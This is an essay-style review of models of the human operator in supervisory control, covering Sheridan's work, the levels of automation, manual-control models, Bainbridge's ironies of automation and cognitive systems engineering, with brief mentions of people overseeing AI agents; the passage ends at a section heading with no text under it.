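# Quantitative models of the human operator's role in supervising automated systems

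## How the operator became a supervisor, and what a model of the operator is

In supervisory control, a computer controls a process, and a person sets the computer's goals, monitors it and occasionally adjusts it. This person, called the operator or supervisor, may run a power station from a control room, fly an airliner on autopilot or direct an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task on its own over many steps, using tools). Since the 1970s, engineers and psychologists have built models of the operator, some of them mathematical, to help decide what the operator should do, how much one operator can oversee and what the operator is responsible for.

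The idea of the operator as a supervisor came out of research on space exploration in the 1960s. When someone on Earth steers a mechanical arm on the Moon, the effect of each movement appears on the operator's screen about three seconds later. An operator who steers continuously keeps correcting errors that no longer exist, and the corrections make the motion unstable. The operator can avoid this by moving the arm a little, stopping, waiting three seconds for the picture and moving again. The US National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) judged direct manual control of this kind time-consuming and impractical.

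Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), two engineers at MIT, proposed in *IEEE Spectrum* that the remote machine carry its own computer and make limited decisions under supervision from Earth. The human would send a subgoal, such as reaching a certain rock and grasping it. The computer on the Moon would then "close the loop" by comparing its sensor readings with the subgoal, correcting the movement at once, and repeating until they matched. The radio delay would remain, but it would fall between subgoals, where it does little harm.

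*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967) was an early test of the idea. People used a pair of simulated fingers to pick up a block and place it in a hole. They could steer the fingers directly or call up three automatic routines that lifted the block, searched for the hole and released the block. McCandlish counted the commands each person sent as a rough measure of the attention the task took. The routines eased the burden on the operator's perception more than they shortened the task, and they took more training to use than direct steering did. Operators also tended to want a picture while a routine was running, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they had intended. McCandlish wrote that, with a rich enough language for giving instructions, the human could cease to be an "operator" and become a "supervisor".

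Sheridan recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that supervisory control also had advantages when distance caused no signal delay, because a local computer can react faster than a distant person when an arm is about to hit or drop something. Similar arrangements spread through aircraft, ships, chemical plants, power stations and hospital monitoring. By 1983 the National Research Council had described a class of jobs that combined "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The operator of such a system seldom takes an important part in running it, but may be needed at an unpredictable moment, with only seconds or minutes to act, and a wrong decision can have very serious consequences.

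Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) distinguish a strict and a broad sense of supervisory control in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop of nine specialists. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and effectors (the motors, valves or other devices by which it acts). In the broad sense, the computer need only condense data for the operator's display or turn a general command into detailed actions, even if it does not check the result. The operator may be unable to tell the two apart, since in both cases everything passes through the computer. The name comes from an analogy with a manager, who gives general directions to a staff and receives summaries back.

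### The five activities of a supervisor

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into five activities: planning what the computer should do, teaching it (also called instructing or programming), monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. The table gives an example of each activity from three kinds of work.

| Activity | Power plant | Aircraft | AI agent that writes software |
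|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Deciding when to start up and shut down | Choosing a route and a descent | Deciding which fault to repair and which tests the repair must pass |
| Teaching | Entering target values for the automatic controllers | Setting a new altitude and heading on the autopilot | Writing the instruction and limiting which files the agent may change |
| Monitoring | Watching temperatures and pressures, and adjusting a target | Checking that the aircraft levels off where it should | Reading the agent's log and its changes as they appear |
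| Intervening | Taking follow-up action after the automatic safeguards have shut down the reactor | Pulling back the control yoke to break out of an automatic landing | Stopping the run and repairing the code by hand |
| Learning | Revising a procedure after a difficult start-up | Noting how the autopilot behaves in gusty wind | Amending the standing instructions for the next task |

The activities form loops of different lengths. Monitoring and small adjustments follow each other quickly, an intervention leads back to new instructions more slowly, and what the supervisor learns may change the plans only much later. In *Automation*, Sheridan adds diagnosis as a separate activity between monitoring and intervening, for a total of six. Diagnosis differs from monitoring because an operator can notice that something is wrong well before knowing what it is.

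### Skill, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, divided behaviour by the kind of thinking it takes, rather than by task as the five activities do. In skill-based behaviour, a person responds smoothly and almost automatically, as when a pilot holds an aircraft level by hand. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and follows a known sequence of actions, as when an operator recognises a pattern of alarms and carries out the procedure for it. In knowledge-based behaviour, no skill or rule fits, so the person has to assess the situation against the goals, think of possible actions and weigh them.

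The National Research Council describes automated systems in which low-level computers take over skill-based work, such as steady control, and a higher-level computer takes over rule-based work, such as recognising patterns. This leaves the human with mostly unfamiliar work, which can arrive all at once in an emergency. The Council cites a count for one large new nuclear plant, where a loss of coolant would set off 500 alarms in the first minute and 800 in the second.

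To reason about such a situation, operators depend on a mental model, which is their own understanding of how the system works and what it will do next. The Council cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a case where a wrong mental model had disastrous results. Sheridan and Hennessy found Rasmussen's scheme strong and useful, though qualitative. They concluded from it that researchers in 1984 could model skill-based and rule-based behaviour, but not yet the knowledge-based behaviour that automation leaves to people.

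### Levels and stages of automation

Between doing everything by hand and leaving everything to a machine lie many intermediate arrangements. The Lockheed L-1011 airliner alone had at least ten. A widely used scale for describing them comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. It has ten levels of automation, which run in substance as follows:

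1. The human does everything, without help from the computer.
2. The computer offers a complete set of possible actions.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one action.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto the action, then carries it out.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the human afterwards.
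8. The computer acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides and acts on its own, ignoring the human.

At level 5 the system does nothing until the operator agrees, but at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects, so a distracted operator has in effect consented. The levels above 6 differ mainly in how much the operator finds out about what the system does.

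A single number does not show which part of the work the computer is doing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can be automated to a different level. The stages follow a common account of human thought, and *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) pairs them with sensing, perceiving, deciding and responding. A cockpit display that collects the positions of nearby aircraft and predicts where they will go is highly automated in the first two stages, but leaves the pilot to choose and fly a manoeuvre. The same division fits office work. Examples in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) include a dashboard of current sales figures, which automates the presentation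 of information, and software that looks for patterns in large data sets, which automates the analysis.

Researchers still often refer to both schemes. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compares its own framework with four influential ones, including the four-stage model. Researchers disagree about whether the levels can guide design or only describe it, and Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects the assumption that more automation must mean less human control.

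### Kinds of model

A model of the operator is a researcher's representation of what the operator does or ought to do. It may be a diagram, a set of equations or a computer program, and it differs from the mental model in the operator's head. The delayed mechanical arm illustrates two distinctions that matter for what follows.

A qualitative model describes the kinds and structure of an operator's activity without yielding numbers. For the arm it is the "move-and-wait" strategy: the operator makes a movement, stops, waits for the picture, judges the remaining error and moves again until the arm reaches its target. A quantitative model yields numbers, such as a detection rate, a waiting time or, here, the time to finish the task. Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, found that under certain circumstances they could predict the time a task would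 take with a delay from measurements that did not depend on the delay. In simplified form the calculation is

t = t₀ + N(tᵣ + t_d)

where t₀ is the time the task takes without delay, N the number of times the operator must stop and wait, tᵣ the operator's reaction time and t_d the delay. Suppose that a task takes 10 seconds without delay and needs four stops, and that the reaction time is 0.2 seconds. With a delay of 3 seconds the predicted time is 10 + 4 × 3.2, or 22.8 seconds. Anyone with a stopwatch can check it.

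But the formula depends on the qualitative model. If operators do not stop and wait, N has no meaning and the prediction fails. McCandlish therefore treated it as an open question whether people would use this strategy when a knob controlled the speed of the simulated fingers rather than their position.

Both accounts of the arm are descriptive, meaning that they concern what real operators do. A normative model specifies what an ideal operator would do, so that real operators can be compared with it. For the arm, an engineer could work out the fewest stops that the precision of the controls allows, and from that the shortest possible time. An operator who takes much longer may need better training or a better display. A normative model doesn't have to be quantitative; it can be a written list of good practice.

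The most demanding standard comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. It derives the best possible course of control from equations for the process, a numerical statement of what counts as good performance, and a specification of the means available. Sheridan and Hennessy expected human supervision always to fall short of this standard. Nobody fully understands the real process, people are limited in speed and precision, and different people usually define good performance differently. Only the limits on speed and precision are failings of the operator, while the other two are gaps in the modeller's knowledge, so a poor score against a normative model is not by itself evidence of poor work.

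Models can also quantify an operator's knowledge, which is less visible than completion times. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, measured it in bits, the unit of information theory. If a system could be in any of 16 states and the operator has no idea which, the uncertainty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. An operator who is sure of one state has no uncertainty left, and so has 4 bits of knowledge. One who gives a probability of one half to one state and a quarter to each of two others still has 1.5 bits of uncertainty, and so has 2.5 bits of knowledge. The measure ignores whether the belief is true, so an operator who is certain of the wrong state also scores 4 bits. Sheridan therefore added a separate measure, calibration, for how well the operator's expectations match the truth or someone else's expectations.

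No single model covers the supervisor's whole job. Sheridan compares modelling the supervision of automation to modelling "management", and expects many partial models of functions such as attention, memory, decision-making and workload (the demand tasks place on a person's limited time and attention).

### Four senses of responsibility

People who argue about the operator's role often use the word "responsibility" in different senses. Role responsibility consists of the duties assigned to a person, for which that person must answer. Causal responsibility is how much a person's actions influence the outcome. Legal responsibility is liability under the law, for example to pay damages or face punishment. Moral responsibility is deserving praise or blame for what one did or failed to do.

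An operator's role responsibility and causal responsibility can differ in a single event. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that the duty not to make errors weighs most heavily on operators when they are the last resort after the automatic systems have failed. But in a nuclear plant, the main safeguards against extreme faults start electronically. During the first moments of such a fault, an operator on shift may have full role responsibility for the reactor but almost no causal responsibility for what happens.

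## The case for defining the operator's role with quantitative models

Engineers had accurate mathematical models of people steering machines well before they tried to model people supervising machines. Sheridan, Richard Pew, William Rouse, Sheldon Baron, Henk Stassen and others wanted to define the operator's role quantitatively, and they took the earlier work as a precedent. They also worried that, as Sheridan and Hennessy put it, government and industry were adopting computer control whether or not anyone knew how to design the operator's job around it.

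### The precedent of manual control

In manual control, a person continuously moves a stick, wheel or lever to keep a machine on course. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020) traces the first models of this task to the 1940s, when Arnold Tustin in Britain described a gunner with the kind of equations engineers already used for machines. Over the next 25 years, engineers wrote similar equations for people flying aircraft, driving cars, steering ships and balancing a broomstick.

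In a typical experiment, a dot wanders unpredictably across a screen and a person moves a stick to bring it back to the centre. The dot's distance from the centre is the error. The stick controls the dot's position, speed or acceleration, depending on the setup. Controlling acceleration is by far the hardest, because the dot keeps moving after the stick has returned to the middle.

One might expect each arrangement to need its own model of the person. But Duane McRuer and colleagues, American engineers who studied pilots, concluded in 1965 that people change their behaviour to suit the machine. If the stick sets the dot's position, the person moves it gradually and lets the correction build up. If it sets the speed, the person moves it in proportion to the error. If it sets the acceleration, the person also responds to how fast the error is changing, and so starts to brake before the dot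 reaches the centre. In all these cases, the person and the machine together respond to an error in almost the same way. The crossover model expresses this regularity:

H(jω) · M(jω) ≈ ω_c e^(−jωτ) / jω

Here H describes the person's response and M the machine's, ω is the frequency of the movement that needs correcting, j is the square root of −1, and τ is the person's delay in reacting. The crossover frequency, ω_c, is the frequency at which the combined response is exactly as large as the error, and the formula holds for frequencies near it. In terms of time, it amounts to a simple rule:

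speed of correction now = ω_c × (error τ seconds ago)

Suppose ω_c is 4 per second, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the dot jumps 1 centimetre off centre. After 0.2 seconds the dot starts moving back at 4 centimetres per second, and it slows as the person sees the error shrink.

The delay largely forces people to adapt in this way. A large ω_c keeps the error small, but if ω_cτ exceeds π/2 (about 1.57), the corrections arrive so late that they add to the error, and the dot swings more and more widely. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit on ω_c is about 7.9 per second. For the mechanical arm on the Moon, where the radio delay brings the total to about 3.2 seconds, the limit falls to about 0.5 per second, which is why people move and wait instead.

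Within that limit, the pattern in the formula is a good compromise. It removes slow drifts almost completely and leaves most of the rapid jitter, which the person could not correct anyway. The task's demands therefore determine most of the model, and the person's individual psychology matters less. Sheridan concluded that engineers should model the human and the machine as one unit. They can then estimate how well a pilot will control a new aircraft before anyone has flown it, as long as a pilot can adapt to it.

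The crossover model covers one person correcting one error, whereas a pilot watches several instruments. The optimal control model, which Baron and Kleinman published in 1969, assumes that a well-trained operator does as well as human limitations allow. The simulated operator sees each instrument slightly late and with some random error. An internal model of the machine predicts what the instruments should show, and the operator corrects the prediction when they show something else. The operator then projects this estimate forward to make up for the delay, and chooses the movements that keep a cost as low as possible. In a simple case the cost is

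J = average of (q × error² + r × (speed of control movement)²)

where the weights q and r express how much accuracy matters compared with smooth, easy control.

Two features made this model attractive to researchers studying supervision. It can represent divided attention by adding more random error to the operator's readings of instruments he or she seldom looks at. It also separates estimating what the machine is doing from controlling it. A pilot who has handed the steering to an autopilot no longer moves the controls but still needs the estimate. The National Research Council reported limited experiments suggesting that such models could be extended to monitoring and occasional decisions. Baron and colleagues had tried to model a flight crew's procedures on the approach to landing, and Kok and Stassen had tried to model the operators of slowly responding systems.

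According to Sheridan, models of manual control could "predict human response with 95% accuracy" by about 1970. The most elaborate were fourth-order equations, which relate a person's response to its rates of change and to earlier events. Sheridan does not specify the task or how accuracy was measured, and applies the figure only to "this one class of human behavior", meaning continuous control. It therefore does not measure how well the models predict an operator's decisions. Sheridan thought the engineering models worked for well-defined tasks but found them "relatively helpless" with activities such as medical diagnosis or managing investments.

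### Why extend the method to supervision?

A pilot who steers by hand produces a continuous record of movements for an engineer to analyse, but a supervisor may do almost nothing for hours. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that such operators take few visible actions, and that the importance of the same action can vary greatly from one moment to another. To judge the operator's work, a researcher has to reconstruct what the operator knew, what choices were open and what each would probably have led to, and this reconstruction is already a model even if nobody has written it down.

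In their 1983 chapter on supervisory control for the National Research Council, Sheridan, Pew, Baruch Fischhoff and Michael Posner based their main argument on this lack of knowledge. Operators with great responsibility and little to do were becoming common, yet there were "no good principles of job design" for them, partly because nobody agreed on how to measure their mental workload. The four warned that the human side could become the bottleneck in these large, expensive and dangerous systems. They believed that earlier work on control and monitoring had laid the foundations for a theory, but that the theory now had to include reasoning, planning and decision-making.

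Designers need numbers to justify a more expensive display. Sheridan and Hennessy note that designers sometimes foresee a side effect of automation, such as operators bypassing a safety system, but lack the hard data to argue for a costly change. The workshop also recommended giving designers written principles, for example that people come to ignore an alarm that is often false. It valued principles because designers can grasp them early, when changes cost little, but admitted that they are vague and don't help with trade-offs. A designer can't use the alarm principle to decide how many false alarms are too many, or to estimate how many real faults would go undetected if the alarm were less sensitive.

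The same argument applies to the operator's duties. Suppose an operator has the duty to overrule a computer's recommendations when they are wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that operators may never do so if the penalty for a mistaken override is too high. As an invented example, suppose the operator believes the computer has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the penalty is 100 units for accepting a wrong recommendation and 20 for overruling a correct one. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 20, or 18, for overruling and 0.1 × 100, or 10, for accepting, so the operator accepts. If management cuts the penalty for a mistaken override from 20 to 10, the expected penalty for overruling falls to 9 and the operator overrules, even though the written duty hasn't changed. The workshop wanted a simple model of this kind, giving the value to the operator of each possible decision from moment to moment, before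 anyone settled how to divide tasks between operator and computer.

Experiments can refute a numerical prediction. The National Research Council observed that psychologists had many theories of how quickly people respond but no general theory of human error. Analysts who estimated a plant's reliability mostly added up recorded rates of human failure. The Council considered this method weakest where it mattered most, in complex diagnosis and in work with computers. The number of errors also depends on how an error is defined. An operator who takes 40 seconds to restore the pressure in a tank has made an error if the limit is 30 seconds, but not if it is 60. A model that predicts how long operators will take can be proved wrong whatever the limit is. The Council added that investigators need some theory of how errors occur to use either statistics or case studies of accidents. Researchers who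 prefer case studies therefore need models too, though not necessarily numerical ones.

A shared model lets results accumulate. Most research before 1983 concerned one particular system. No two industrial plants are alike, including in management style and training, so a finding from one may not hold in another. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted models to serve as a common point of reference. If a laboratory experiment shows how the time to notice a change grows with the number of displays, a model can use that result to predict the time in a full control room, where observers can check the prediction. The workshop's plan for moving between laboratory, simulator and working plant depended on such a framework.

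**Disasters are too rare to learn from directly.** The National Research Council describes each emergency as one draw from an enormous set of possible events, most of which will never happen during the life of the system. Studying those that do happen is slow. In 1981, Pew and colleagues examined operators' decisions in nuclear plant failures. Each event took nearly 120 hours of work, and they had access to only four major ones. Experience can also mislead operators, who may prevent each mishap from happening again and then believe that the whole system is safe. Simulator training often had the same weakness, because instructors repeated a few standard emergencies, such as an engine fire, until the responses became fixed habits.

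The strongest of the four reasons for wanting models is that they can be run for combinations of failures that have never occurred, which accident investigations cannot cover. This argument also gives the least assurance that the models will be right, because the rarity of accidents makes them hard to check. The Council compared the difficulty to validating models of a society and its economy.

### The Sarasota workshop's verdict

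The workshop behind Sheridan and Hennessy's report met for two days in Sarasota, Florida, in February 1983. Sheridan chaired it, and Pew, Rouse, Stassen and Rasmussen took part. Its members had good reason to favour modelling, but they judged the results of a decade's work on the human supervisor "not very promising" as a source of concise models that designers could readily apply.

The published quantitative models each described a single function, such as monitoring, planning or intervening. None applied to more than one of three situations: starting and stopping a process, adjusting it during normal running, and managing a fault. Researchers had only separate qualitative models of each situation as a whole. Nobody could join a model of an operator watching a healthy plant to a model of the same operator diagnosing a fault and predict what would happen during the transition. No model could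 yet describe knowledge-based behaviour.

The workshop's members nevertheless called for more models, both qualitative and quantitative. They had come to see supervision as a combination of many activities, which makes it much harder to model than steering. This explains the poor results but gives no reason to expect better ones. Their practical argument is more persuasive. Engineers tended to automate whatever they could and leave the rest to the operator. The members thought that even incomplete models of how people solve problems could help engineers divide the work more deliberately, giving well-defined tasks to the computer and ill-defined ones to the human. Researchers also needed a theory to decide which features of a control room an experiment had to reproduce, since no simulation can include everything.

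The report suggested that researchers could assess operators' knowledge by asking them how likely the system is to respond in various ways to a given action, then comparing the answers with what happens. An operator whose confident predictions often fail needs better training or information. The US Weather Service had collected probability forecasts from its staff for about 15 years and given them modest feedback on their accuracy.

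The calibration measure that Sheridan proposed puts a number on this comparison. One version of it is the relative entropy,

C = Σ q log₂(q/p)

where p is the probability that the operator gives to each possible state of the system, q is the true or reference probability, and the sum runs over all the states. Suppose that a warning light signals a real fault one time in four, but the operator expects one time in sixteen. The formula gives a mismatch of about 0.26 bits. If the operator's expectation is correct, the mismatch is zero. If the operator has ruled out a fault completely, it is infinite. Sheridan found this reasonable, because by the rules of probability no amount of evidence can raise a belief that starts at zero.

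Sheridan also tried to quantify the imprecise words operators think in. In a "fuzzy set", a word can apply to a degree between 0 and 1, so "small" might fit a reading of 1 completely, a reading of 2 less well and a reading of 5 not at all. In preliminary experiments, people watched a system whose workings they could not see, wrote rules about its failures and gave the words in their rules fuzzy meanings. They did this naturally, and their rules were effective at predicting the system's responses. These methods quantify what an operator believes and means, but they do not show how an operator gets from a belief to a plan when no familiar rule applies, which is the gap the workshop identified.

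The workshop's aim was more modest than Sheridan's original one. *Toward a General Model of Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1976) proposed a single scheme for aircraft, nuclear plants, chemical plants and industrial robots, in which a person divides attention among displays and occasionally sends a new program to a computer. Eight years later, Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that no single or simple model of supervision was appropriate yet, though existing models were useful for analysis and experiment. Their conclusion fits the evidence better, but it gives up some of what made manual control an attractive precedent. In manual control, one short formula covered very different machines because the combined behavior of person and machine stayed similar from one machine to another. Nobody has found a comparable constant for the whole of a supervisor's work.

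### The social argument and Sheridan's four dilemmas

The engineers who wanted models were also concerned about what automation did to workers. In 1981 Sheridan, Tibor Vámos and Shuhei Aida gave a plenary paper on automation, culture and society at the Kyoto congress of the International Federation of Automatic Control, and the journal *Automatica* republished it in 1983. In *IFAC 2002 Milestone Report for the area "Social Impact of Automation"*, Mårtensson and Černetič (2002) count the paper as one of two historic milestones in the field. In *Revisiting the Social Impact of Automation*, Černetič, Strmčnik and Brandt (2002) cite its observations that automation redistributes jobs and that changes in the content of work can alienate workers from what they do.

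The paper also addressed how far automation should go by scaling the "degrees of assistance" that a computer might give a supervisor, according to *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors* (Martin, Kivinen and colleagues, 1991). With such a scale, workers and managers as well as engineers can discuss a choice between specific arrangements rather than a general unease about automation. The scale is not yet a quantitative model, because the order of its steps does not predict how well people will perform at each one or how they will feel about the work.

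In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, Sheridan, one of the founders of the quantitative programme, describes four dilemmas that new forms of automation had made worse. All four are difficulties for the programme.

The dilemma of determinism versus free will concerns goals. Engineers used to take a system's goals as given and measure performance against them. Once computers take over routine control, the human's remaining task is to set the goals, and Sheridan doubted that anyone could get supervisors to state theirs exactly. This made the new systems "essentially impossible to analyze and evaluate". In the optimal control model, the problem is how to choose the weights q and r. A researcher can choose them for a tracking experiment, but if one manager of a plant cares most about output and another about safety, no measurement of the operator will reveal the right values.

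Analysts face a dilemma between reliability and creativity in dealing with human error. Some would treat people like machine parts, estimating their failure rates and trying to eliminate every deviation. Others would tolerate small errors, because people learn and invent by trying things out. Sheridan reports that many investigators of industrial accidents took the second view, concluding that operators with more freedom would have discovered for themselves what was going wrong in time to prevent the large error. A model that counts every departure from procedure as a failure would leave out this benefit.

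Sheridan's third dilemma is between using new technology and avoiding the alienation of workers. Remote-controlled robots keep people out of dangerous places and give them greater strength and precision, but they also separate operators from the product and may take away skills central to their identity. Operators may not understand what the machine will do next, may feel inferior to it or enslaved by it, and may stop accepting responsibility for what it does. Sheridan proposed education and giving operators a say in whether and how an employer introduces such machines, neither of which depends on a model of the operator.

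Members of the International Federation of Automatic Control were divided over the dilemma of objectivity versus advocacy. One group built mathematical models of people in control systems, and another worked to improve the lives of people in automated factories. In 1984 Sheridan surveyed twenty experts from the two groups with the Delphi method, in which experts usually answer in several rounds and see a summary of one another's views in between. Martin and colleagues report that the modellers preferred quantitative data and experiments and regarded variation between people as a nuisance, while the other group preferred qualitative data and interpretation and regarded the variation as an asset. By 1991 Martin and colleagues thought that more people were managing to combine the two approaches. Sheridan wrote that both groups considered both viewpoints essential but found them very difficult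 to combine.

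## The case for qualitative study of operators at work

Other researchers agreed that automation had left operators with badly designed jobs, but doubted that equations could capture the problems with those jobs. Lisanne Bainbridge, Jens Rasmussen, Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and others wanted to find out first what operators do and know, because much of a supervisor's work is unplanned, and even precise measurements of the planned work would miss it.

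### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, drew mainly on industrial process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one would expect. In her argument, a designer who considers the operator unreliable and inefficient automates as much as possible. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The designer also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, with little support for any of them.

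The operator's remaining work is mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, and more of it than usual, because something has usually gone wrong. Studies of process operators had shown that an experienced person brings a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how far to move a control and when. A veteran who has spent years watching an automatic controller may therefore act like a beginner when it fails, and may not be able to tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from a misjudged correction.

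Operators also need to understand the process well, because only then can they devise a strategy for an unfamiliar fault. People develop this understanding by trying things and seeing the results, and they easily recall only what they use often, so they retain little from classroom teaching alone. In 1983, former manual operators supervised many of the automated plants, and Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants relied on skills that later generations of operators would never acquire.

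Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs time to form a picture of the plant's current state. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must take over from a computer immediately has to decide with very little information.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm therefore has to monitor the process, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log was a traditional way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

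Bainbridge considered it a more serious irony that management installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. If engineers can specify the decisions fully, the computer makes them faster than a person can, using more variables and more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check them as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it may not be good enough to tell which of the computer's decisions to reject. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The task can also be unwelcome. At one automated plant, managers had to be present during the night shift or the operators would switch the process to manual.

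The proposed remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and how easily and cheaply the plant can be stopped. If stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut down automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make it reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators can practise a few responses thoroughly enough to give themselves time to think. They could also run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can control it. If operators must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

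No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to cover general strategies. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the plant to provide intelligence. Ironically, the most successful systems, which rarely need a human, may also need the greatest investment in training.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Experiments showed the limits of vigilance, but the studies of manual skill only compared beginners with experienced operators. They do not show whether an experienced operator who stops practising falls back to a beginner's level, or how soon. Such a decline is plausible, which is enough for the argument, but a manager deciding how often operators should practise needs to know how quickly they lose skill without it.

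### Human and machine as one cognitive system

In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999, first published in 1983), Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying the operator and the machine together as a "cognitive system". Such a system uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and adapt its actions. The operator has a model of the machine, and the designer has built into the machine an image of the operator, made up of assumptions about what a person will notice, understand and do. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to match this image to how people actually think as well as to their physical abilities.

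Sheridan had also concluded from manual control that engineers should model person and machine as one unit. In manual control, however, the task stays the same and the person adapts only the response to an error. In a cognitive system, the person can also view the problem differently and change the plan.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, explain how a mismatch arises by treating the machine as a finite automaton, an idealised device with a fixed set of states and two rules:

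next state = λ(current state, input)

output = δ(current state, input)

The rules cover only the inputs the designer foresaw. If the operator does something else, the machine may ignore it, return to a default state or misinterpret it. Suppose a tank controller treats "40" as a level of 40% in one mode and as a flow of 40 litres per second in another. An operator who has the wrong mode in mind types 40, and the tank overflows. The controller followed its rules and the operator typed a sensible number, so an engineer examining either alone would find no fault. To prevent every such case, the designer would have to make operators interpret each display in one of a few prescribed ways, as if they were automata too. Hollnagel and Dekker think no designer can foresee all the ways people will interpret information, because working conditions keep changing.

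This is why they want researchers to study real work. They distinguish "work-as-imagined", how people assume a job is done, from "work-as-done". One example is Cook and Woods's research on anaesthetic teams using new equipment to monitor patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to rearrange the display before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and called that window up. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although someone had to set it up each time. A researcher who only timed the team's responses during surgery would have missed this preparation and credited the equipment for performance that depended on it.

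Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that variation in how people work is indispensable because it fills the gaps between a design and reality. They cite evidence that breaking a rule can be safer than following it, particularly in situations the rule's writers did not foresee. They also discuss the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which software that the pilots did not know about pushed the aircraft's nose down. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training. The crews therefore had no suitable procedure and no chance to develop the skill to improvise one.

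People have long blamed individuals for faults that lie in the work. Woods and Cook recall in *Perspectives on Human Error* that the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed an assistant in 1796 because the assistant's observations differed from Maskelyne's. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and identified systematic factors behind such discrepancies by comparing observers' timings. The case therefore supports studying the work closely, but not specifically with qualitative methods.

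Researchers in this tradition observe people at work, interview them about difficult decisions, ask them to think aloud and have them sort cards into groups to show how they classify things. Ethnographers use some of the same methods, but according to the overview *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, cognitive systems engineers look at specific issues, often over a limited period, and aim for results that designers can use directly. Hollnagel and Dekker also recommend blunter questions, such as "What is the stupidest thing we're asking you to do".

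### Why mental models are hard to elicit

Designers and trainers would like to know an operator's mental model, but the psychologist Neville Moray, in a chapter of *From Muscles to Music* (edited by Borys and Wittenberg, 2003), complains that it is often unclear whether having one means more than knowing what to do in various situations. If it doesn't, a researcher who infers the model from an operator's actions cannot then use it to explain those actions.

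Moray suggests thinking of the mental model as a many-to-one mapping from the plant to the mind. Suppose that a cooling system has three pumps with four instruments each. An experienced operator groups the 12 readings by pump, and the pumps into one cooling system. This leaves less to think about, and because the readings tend to change together, the operator can check a few and estimate the rest. Diagnosis requires working in the opposite direction, from the knowledge that the cooling is failing back to the right pump and reading, and the simplified model does not guarantee that the operator will find them.

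An operator may also have several models of the same plant. If someone asks why the steam temperature rose, the operator could answer that a colleague turned a control clockwise, that the neutron flux increased or that the crew wanted more electricity. Moray thinks each kind of answer probably comes from a separate model. People learn the first kind on the job and the second at university, and may never connect them, which could explain why teaching theory does little to improve fault-finding. If the models are separate, a researcher's choice of question may also determine which one the operator reveals. Skill-based behaviour is even harder to elicit because people have trouble putting it into words.

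Some of the information an operator uses is held outside the operator's head. In another chapter of Borys and Wittenberg's volume, the engineer René van Paassen discusses Edwin Hutchins's study of navigation on naval ships. A sailor looks for a landmark on the shore and lines up a sighting device with it. The position of the device records the landmark's direction, so the sailor can look away and attend to the next step. A researcher who asked only what the sailor remembered would miss this part of the process.

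Van Paassen makes a similar criticism of quantitative models. The crossover model predicts the same performance with two quite different cockpit displays, because it has no term for the display. The optimal control model can in theory represent a poor display as extra noise, but in practice it needs considerable tuning to match what operators do. Van Paassen accepts that a model that only imitates an operator's behaviour can be good enough for testing a design. But to explain that behaviour or suggest improvements, a model also has to represent how people use the things around them.

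### Developers who oversee software agents

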